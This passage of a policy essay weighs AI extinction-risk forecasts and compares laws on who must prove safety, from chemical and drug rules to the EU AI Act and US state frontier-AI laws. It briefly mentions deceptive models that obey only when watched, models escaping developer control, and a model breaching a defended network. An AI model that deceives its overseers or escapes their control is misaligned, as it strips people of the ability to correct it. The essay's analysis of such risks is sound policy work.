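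If the first event happened, the sceptics' odds would rise about tenfold, while the concerned group's would barely change. Some of the concerned participants thought such a discovery might reduce the danger by prompting governments to act. A theoretical solution to alignment would greatly reassure the concerned group but leave the sceptics' estimates unchanged. So the two groups had different priors and also disagreed about what the evidence would mean. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, the sceptic and the worried person agreed that the test result was ten times as likely if the system was dangerous.

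Whether the first event would happen was the best question Rosenberg and colleagues found for bringing the groups together. They calculated that learning the answer would be expected to close only 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair. For each group, the most informative question due to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

Both sides accepted a version of Sagan's demand that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely go as predicted. The concerned group started from what happened to many large mammals when humans arrived. Each side compared AI with a different set of past cases, and in effect that choice put the burden of proof on the other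 side.

The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work. For a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being, the concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. But the concerned group gave a 35% chance of such a disaster before 2100, and the sceptics 7.6%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful enough to be dangerous.

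### What later rounds found

It therefore matters which group has predicted AI progress better. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

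If the four results were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four depend on how fast AI improves in general, so the real figure is much lower. Still, sceptics who expected most of the danger to come after 2100 because AI would develop slowly should probably expect some of it sooner.

This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. Across all subjects, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the experts were further off about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The institute found no significant correlation between people's short-run accuracy and how much existential risk they expected, so a good record on questions that resolve within three years is little help in choosing between estimates of 0.1% and 10%.

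The institute has since started a panel that regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time the institute repeated a question, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating questions can show whether people respond to events, which a single survey can't. In a later round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked about a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity from any cause, and separately about one caused directly by AI. Asking both makes it easier to tell whether someone is worried about AI in particular or expects disasters in general.

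### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely on these estimates at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

A forecaster can estimate the probability of an event in three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings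 dressed up as numbers".

One argument against trusting a forecaster's judgement because of her record is that a record can't show whether she is good at estimating very small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports anything below 1%. With one common scoring method, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the other forecaster score better. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

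Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to go into AI research. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities partly because they make forecasters accountable, since we can check who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress. That is a good reason to ask for forecasts about AI progress, but a weaker reason to trust estimates of extinction risk, because the tournament found no link between those estimates and how accurately people predicted AI progress.

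Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that nobody can justify a precise figure, but that doesn't mean governments can do without one. A government that refuses to consider any probability still has to permit or restrict a system, and permitting it makes sense only if the chance of danger is below some threshold, even if nobody states that threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor defend their default by arguing that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This respectable political principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. But reasonable people can also reject the belief that AI is safe, and they can't opt out of a catastrophe that somebody else's AI causes.

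Unreliable numbers can also be good enough for some decisions. Take the final medians from the 2023 study, 0.12% and 20%, and suppose that a policy would remove the danger completely:

| Loss from a catastrophe compared with the policy's cost | Act if the risk is above | Sceptics (0.12%) | Concerned (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| 100 times | 1% | Don't act | Act |
| 4 times | 25% | Don't act | Don't act |

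The two groups need to settle their disagreement only to decide on the policy in the middle row. Several sceptics seem to have recognised this. One said a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

### Relying on resilience

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to change the world much as electricity did, over decades, because companies and institutions are slow to adopt new technology even when it works well. That would leave time to correct mistakes. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and to be wary of limiting powerful AI to a few companies. Much of the protection against misuse would come from outside the model, such as email filters that can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI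 wrote them.

This amounts to a survival story in which AI becomes very capable but spreads slowly, and society adapts. Cappelen and colleagues' list doesn't quite include it. People don't have to agree on the probability of extinction before building resilience, because better filters and stronger computer security are worth having even if that probability is tiny. Resilience also helps with the gradual risks that worry Vredenburgh.

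Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what AI can do from how quickly people put it to use, so the rapid progress of AI since 2025 is weaker evidence against their view than it may seem. But slow adoption protects us only from harms that depend on adoption. A model that can break into a well-defended network can do so whether or not the network's owner uses AI. Resilience depends on recovery, so it offers much less protection against a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to recover. Anyone who relies on resilience in that case has the burden of proving that society would withstand the first such attack.

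### The spread of public estimates

In September 2026, Axios collected some well-known estimates. Yampolskiy, who wants developers to prove their systems safe, put the probability of doom at 99.99%. Elon Musk had said about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, between 10% and 25%. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thought doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, said 10% to 20%, but added that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

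*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a similar list, including 46% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding advocate of halting AI. It warns that many people don't say what period their estimates cover. Since they also use "doom" in different senses, two people could have the same expectations and still publish different numbers.

Such lists also consist mostly of people known for their views on the risk. Surveys are better, but their results depend on who answers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. When the organisers of a Harvard event put a slightly reworded version of the question to their audience, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Because the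 audience had chosen to attend and the wording differed, this isn't good evidence that the public's estimate is ten times as high as researchers'.

Even a single survey can support opposite decisions. The researchers' median estimate was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. A regulator who restricts AI when the risk exceeds 10% would restrict it if they used the mean but not if they used the median. The survey does show that some people who understand AI take the danger seriously, but experts disagree about how great it is, since the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

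Estimates from AI models vary far less. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the same question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates.

Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, even though they look like a consensus. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and the models were probably trained on many of the same texts. If 241 people read the same newspaper and repeat its estimate, we learn what the newspaper printed, but asking another thousand readers won't tell us whether the estimate was right.

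## Laws that say who must prove what

A legislature can decide who must produce evidence about the risk of catastrophe without knowing whether that risk is 0.1% or 10%. Laws on chemicals, drugs and workplaces have assigned this duty for decades, and laws on AI have begun to do so. People who want to assign it to companies often appeal to the precautionary principle, but they use that name for at least three different rules.

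### Three precautionary principles

Governments adopted the mildest version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a government can't put off cost-effective protection merely because scientists aren't fully certain. It can still decide that a measure costs too much, and somebody still has to show that there is a threat.

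A stronger version is that uncertainty justifies action. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in Wisconsin in 1998, called for precautionary measures against threats of harm even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. The strongest version is that whoever proposes an activity must prove it safe. The statement included this too, and the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 was about as strong, since it called for activities not to proceed if people don't fully understand their potential harm to nature.

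Of the three versions, only the strongest reverses the burden of proof. Suppose one test gives weak evidence that a new AI model could help people make weapons. Under the mildest version, the company can't dismiss the evidence just because it falls short of proof. Under the stronger one, a regulator can require safeguards because of it. Under the strongest, the company must show that the model is safe even if no test has found such evidence.

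In February 2000, the European Commission said that precautionary measures should be proportionate, take account of the benefits and drawbacks of acting and not acting, and change as evidence came in. It noted that European law already put the burden of proof on the producer for products that need approval before sale, such as drugs and pesticides. For other products, the Commission thought authorities could do the same in particular cases, but not as a general rule.

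In 2002 a European court considered how much evidence a precautionary measure needs. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers fed to animals to speed their growth, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. Pfizer, which made the drug, sued. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk, but the court upheld the ban. It held that regulators can't act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a scientifically unverified conjecture, but that they don't have to wait for conclusive proof. The court also refused to require proof of zero risk, since nobody could provide it.

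This rule seems reasonable for AI, though hard to apply. A story about an AI takeover is conjecture if nothing outside the story supports it. But researchers have tested some of the steps in such stories, and GPT-6.2 Astra's success against a well-defended network is scientific evidence about one of them. A court would have to decide whether evidence for some steps is enough when there is little for others, such as an AI wanting to kill people.

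### Older laws and their results

In the late 1970s, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but most of the evidence came from workers exposed to much more than 10 parts per million. OSHA relied on a policy of presuming that a carcinogen has no safe level unless somebody proves otherwise.

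The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. According to the leading opinion, OSHA first had to show that the existing limit more likely than not left workers facing a "significant" risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly wouldn't be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant.

OSHA then estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million of benzene over a working lifetime would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and in 1987 it adopted the same limit the Court had struck down. Two public health researchers, William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan, estimated in 1989 that exposure above that limit between 1978 and 1987 would eventually kill between 30 and 490 people. Putting the burden of proof on the agency produced better evidence, but workers kept breathing benzene while the agency collected it.

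Under the benzene standard, an AI regulator would have to show that there was probably a significant risk of catastrophe, not that a catastrophe was likely. If one in a thousand counts as significant, the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey is far above that threshold. But courts also require substantial evidence, and it is doubtful that they would accept a survey of opinions.

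US law on chemicals had a similar default and a worse result. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without new tests. To order a test, the EPA usually had to show first that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without a test. Over roughly the next three decades, the EPA required tests of about 200 of these chemicals and restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals. In 1991, a court overturned most of the EPA's 1989 ban on most asbestos products because the agency hadn't shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. Congress amended the act in 2016, and a new chemical now needs a positive finding from the EPA before it goes on sale.

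The EU's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 with the slogan "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year has to register it and supply safety data. By the last main deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances. The European Chemicals Agency found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the registrations it checked in 2018, although it had mostly chosen registrations it suspected of having gaps.

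REACH puts the burden of production on companies, which can't sell a substance without providing data on it, but it doesn't make them prove that every substance is safe. To restrict a registered substance, the authorities generally still have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk. Companies have to justify continued use only for substances on a special list, such as some that cause cancer.

Drug companies carry a heavier burden of proof. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing it for safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to provide evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but the drug could go on sale automatically if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found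 the application for thalidomide inadequate and asked for more data. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and made companies prove that their drugs work.

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 reverses the burden of proof after something has gone wrong. Employers have to protect people from risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". If prosecutors show that an employer exposed somebody to a risk, section 40 makes the employer prove that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable. The employer only has to show that this is more likely than not. In 2002 the Court of Appeal rejected the objection that this rule violated the presumption of innocence, partly because employers are the ones who know what precautions they could have taken.

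A version of section 40 for AI would let companies release models without permission, but would require them to justify their precautions after an accident. That could work well for serious accidents after which courts still function. It would give companies no extra reason to avoid causing human extinction, because there would be no trial afterwards.

### What the comparisons show about cause

Thalidomide did less harm in the United States than in Europe, and putting the burden of proof on companies probably saved lives in this case. But the outcome also depended on the reviewer, Kelsey. The 1938 law allowed her to demand evidence but didn't require her to, and it gave the FDA only 60 days, which a less stubborn reviewer might have let run out.

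It is also hard to tell how much harm the 1962 law caused. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs in the United States fell from about 42 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. He blamed the law and thought it did patients more harm than good. But the number also fell in Britain, which didn't have the same law. Later researchers who compared the two countries still blamed regulation for part, but not all, of the American decline.

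Deaths of employees at work in Britain fell from 651 in 1974 to well under 200 a year in the 2020s. But the 1974 act also created a new safety regulator, and many people have since moved from mines and factories to offices, where fatal accidents are less likely, so nobody can say how many of the lives saved are due to section 40.

Comparing the two chemicals laws is more informative, at least about data. Thousands of companies submitted safety data because REACH barred them from selling without it, while the EPA had to fight for it one chemical at a time. It is much less clear how many illnesses REACH has prevented, because chemicals can take decades to cause cancer and people's exposure was changing anyway.

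These laws provide fairly good evidence that the burden of proof affects who produces evidence and what happens in the meantime. They provide weaker evidence about how much harm the burden prevents, and almost none about harms nobody has ever seen. A drug company can test its product on a few thousand patients, but an AI company can't run a trial to find out whether its system would cause extinction.

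### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The act presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that the model will meet it.

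The developer can try to rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category. This reverses the burden of proof, because an inconclusive argument counts against the developer.

But the developer loses very little if it fails. It has to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it doesn't need the Commission's permission to release it. The Commission can demand safeguards after its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", and can restrict or withdraw a model if necessary. So the act presumes danger in classifying which models need extra care, but the regulator largely has to find a reason to stop one. Since August 2, 2026, a year after the rules began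 to apply, the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the safety chapter must identify the systemic risks, test the model and compare the results with criteria it set in advance, allowing a safety margin. It can release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also explain its reasoning in a report to the EU's AI Office, normally before the model goes on the market. Companies usually also need outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

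The code therefore requires something close to a safety case. Its weakness is that each company writes its own criteria and judges whether it has met them, although the AI Office can object. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and show how it does so.

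### California's veto and its successor

California came close to a stronger law in 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the bill, SB 1047, would have let a developer make a "positive safety determination" only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. Developers that couldn't would have had to take extra precautions. This resembled Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the company had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could rule that out.

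Legislators dropped that test before passing the bill. The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk and, from 2026, required them to get a yearly independent audit.

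SB 1047 would not have required developers to prove safety, though it looks as if it would have, and opponents often treated it that way. Developers wouldn't have needed approval, and the state's attorney general would have had to sue any that broke the rules. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* points out that reasonable care is the ordinary common-law standard, and that nobody would have had to "prove" anything. But developers would have had to produce evidence, because the bill required them to write down how they would test for unreasonable risk.

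The governor vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he also wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science" and praised federal work on "demonstrable risks". Both demands are hard to satisfy for a catastrophe that has never happened, unless evidence about its early steps is enough, and he didn't say whether it was. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

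Newsom's other main objection, which didn't concern the burden of proof, was that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller and more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This is a reason to cover more models or to choose them better, but not to exempt the large ones.

Exactly a year later he signed a weaker law, SB 53, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models. It has applied since January 1, 2026, and requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These include an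 AI model escaping its developer's control, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

SB 53 does not prohibit releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. A developer that accurately describes a serious risk and follows its own framework can still release the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that a federal law should instead let agencies set and enforce minimum safety standards. It cited a New York bill as a better example.

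### New York removes its ban

The bill it praised was New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

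Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced the original text and dropped the ban. The amended act is much like SB 53. Developers must publish and follow a framework, and must summarise their risk assessments before or when they release a model. The bill also removed the requirement to keep repeatable test records and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

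Some of the amendments made the law stricter. The threshold for harm to people fell from 100 dead or seriously injured to more than 50. The original also excluded many harms that another person inflicted using a model, unless that person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of what the developer did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amendments removed this limit. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

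Only one remaining rule can bar a company from operating a frontier model in New York. The company must first file a disclosure statement with its addresses, its main owners and three people to contact, and it can be fined $1,000 a day if it fails to do so. A company that files on time can release a model even if the model poses an unreasonable risk. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the attorney general announced a team to enforce the act on November 17.

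Illinois's governor signed a similar law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going further than the other two because large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

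*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards. They won't decide whether a model is safe. These checks are useful, since Anthropic ran 133 million chats without its bioweapon filters before it noticed. But a company with a weak framework can pass, and the New York law lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

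| Law or code, as of December 2026 | Default if the evidence is inconclusive | Who bears the burden | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models above 10²⁵ operations (in force) | The model counts as a systemic risk, but the developer can release it | The developer, to escape the extra duties | "Sufficiently substantiated" arguments |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer doesn't release the model | The developer | Risks acceptable by criteria the developer set |
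| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Release | The state, in court | Failure to take reasonable care, or an unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 1, 2026) | Release | The state, in court | A missing or false disclosure, or a breach of the developer's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act, original (replaced in March 2026) | Release | The state, in court | An unreasonable risk of critical harm |
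| New York RAISE Act, amended (from January 1, 2027) | Release | The state, in court | Much as in SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Release | The developer for the yearly audit, the state for fines | Compliance with the developer's own framework |

The American laws therefore put part of the burden of production on developers and leave the burden of persuasion with the state. Even the versions critics attacked as bans would have required the state to show that a risk was unreasonable.

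Congress may replace the state laws. A House draft from June would preempt them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws, but with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. That power would go further than any of the state laws. It would still differ from drug approval if the government had to find a model unsafe before blocking it. A model that nobody had time to examine would then go on sale, much as a drug could after 60 days under the 1938 law.

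### Proposals for a stronger reversal

In *Affirmative safety*, Akash Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators choose the risks and set an acceptable level for each, and that developers then show that the risks are below those levels. In their example, the limit is 1 in 100,000 both for AI-enabled biological weapons causing a major global security risk and for a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They compare this with nuclear power, where a reactor's designers have to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

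A developer would support its argument with evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the company itself, such as its security and how it would respond to an emergency. One suggested test gives the developer 100 models that behave identically, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when they think somebody is watching. The developer has to pick out the deceptive ones by looking inside them. Tests for dangerous capabilities catch an unknown share of dangerous models, and this test would help with that problem.

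Wasil and colleagues give their thresholds as illustrations and don't say what period they cover, which would matter in a real law. If 1 in 100,000 is a yearly limit for each company, ten companies that only just met it for ten years would together create about a 0.1% chance of such a disaster. Even that limit would be very hard to meet, because a developer would have to be almost certain of its whole safety argument. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings hadn't yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen such an argument.

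In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement that sets a different standard. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Anyone who wants to build superintelligence would therefore have to persuade both scientists and the public first. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers.

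Scientific consensus is a familiar standard, but the statement doesn't specify which scientists count, how many can dissent, or how low a risk they would have to agree on. Researchers' estimates run from 0 to 70%, so the condition is far from being met. It is also circular, because scientists might not be able to agree that a superintelligence is safe without studying one. They could study weaker systems, but would then have to extrapolate to a much more capable one. Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave little warning of what GPT-6 Astra could do a generation later. Supporters can reply that if nobody can find out whether something is safe without risking everyone's life, that is a good reason not to build it.

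Laws and proposals use the same measure, the computing power used in training, to impose very different burdens. Miotti would ban training above 10²⁴ operations outside his proposed international institution. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but the developer can rebut that presumption. California requires some documentation above 10²⁶ operations.

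### Objections and replies

A regulator can require an AI system's risk to be below a stated level without requiring it to be zero. Many people object that nobody can prove an AI system safe, and they are right if "safe" means zero risk. But the European court rejected that standard for antibiotics, and the FDA doesn't apply it to drugs either. It approves chemotherapy, which is plainly harmful, when the benefits are large enough.

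The level can also depend on the system. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would require extensive guarantees of safety and control before anyone developed the most capable and dangerous systems, with lighter rules for weaker or more specialised ones. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, want "good, not perfect" thresholds with a safety margin for what nobody can measure well. These proposals answer the objection for most models, but it still partly applies to the most capable ones, because a developer may be unable to show even that the risk is below 1%. A demanding standard would then amount to a ban for now, as Yampolskiy's would.

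Precaution can also block benefits. If Peltzman was even partly right, the 1962 drug law kept useful medicines from patients. A regulator will tend to worry too much about victims of a bad drug because they are easy to find, while people who die waiting for a good one are counted as having died of their disease. This is a serious objection to putting a heavy burden of proof on every AI system, but it is weaker if a company can release a model in stages, first to a few hundred supervised users and then to more, and can withdraw it if something goes wrong. The FDA similarly requires much less evidence to test a drug on a few volunteers than to sell it.

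Staged release doesn't help once a company has published the weights, or if the danger is that the model will escape from the company's own computers. A regulator could reasonably demand more evidence in those cases than before an ordinary release.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option. Building AI might cause a catastrophe, and so might not building it, if it would have prevented a pandemic. Neither side can prove that its choice is safe, so a principle that requires proof from both gives no guidance. Sunstein is right about the principle in its most general form, but no actual law takes that form. The FDA, for example, requires evidence that a drug is safe before it can be sold, but doesn't require anyone to prove that keeping it off the market is safe.

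That still leaves the question of why one option should get the heavier burden. Vermeer argues against halting AI because we shouldn't give up its benefits for a highly uncertain catastrophe, but he doesn't explain why the burden should fall on restriction. Under a threshold based on the losses from each mistake, the answer depends on the size of those losses. Irreversibility can also decide between otherwise balanced options, since we can end a mistaken delay but can't undo an extinction.

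Finally, a heavy burden of proof may help established companies. If a safety case costs $10 million, that is 2% of yearly revenue for a company earning $500 million and 20% for one earning $50 million. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exempt smaller companies from most of their duties for this reason, but a small company might still build a dangerous model, as Newsom feared. The US chemicals law helped incumbents in another way, by letting old chemicals stay on the market while new ones faced a review. An AI law that covered only new models would likewise favor those already on sale. It would be fairer to apply the same standard to every model with the same capabilities and to help small companies pay for the tests.

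### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired and a large group of experts published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early on limited evidence, their measures may be unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to do anything. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the risk of waiting in its analysis of SB 53, noting that AI capabilities might leap suddenly.

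The dilemma is real, but besides imposing a ban or doing nothing, governments can require companies to produce evidence. This can be worthwhile even for somebody who would permit a model today.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and that wrongly permitting it would be nine times as bad as wrongly restricting it. Call the cost of wrongly restricting it 1. Permitting the model has an expected cost of 0.05 × 9, or 0.45, and restricting it has an expected cost of 0.95. Now suppose that a test costs 0.1, catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the regulator restricts the model only when the test flags it, the expected cost is

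0.1 + (0.05 × 0.2 × 9) + (0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.24

The first term covers the test, the second missed dangers, and the third false alarms. The total for requiring the test is about half the total for permitting the model without testing it, and a quarter of the total for restricting it without testing it. But if the test caught only 30% of dangerous models, the total for requiring it would be about 0.46, and permitting the model without testing it would be slightly better.

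The best argument for the state laws is that incident reports and published test results could help a legislature decide later whether to require more. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But the laws in California and New York let developers choose their own tests, so a regulator can learn what a company found without learning whether its tests would have caught a dangerous model 80% of the time or 30%.
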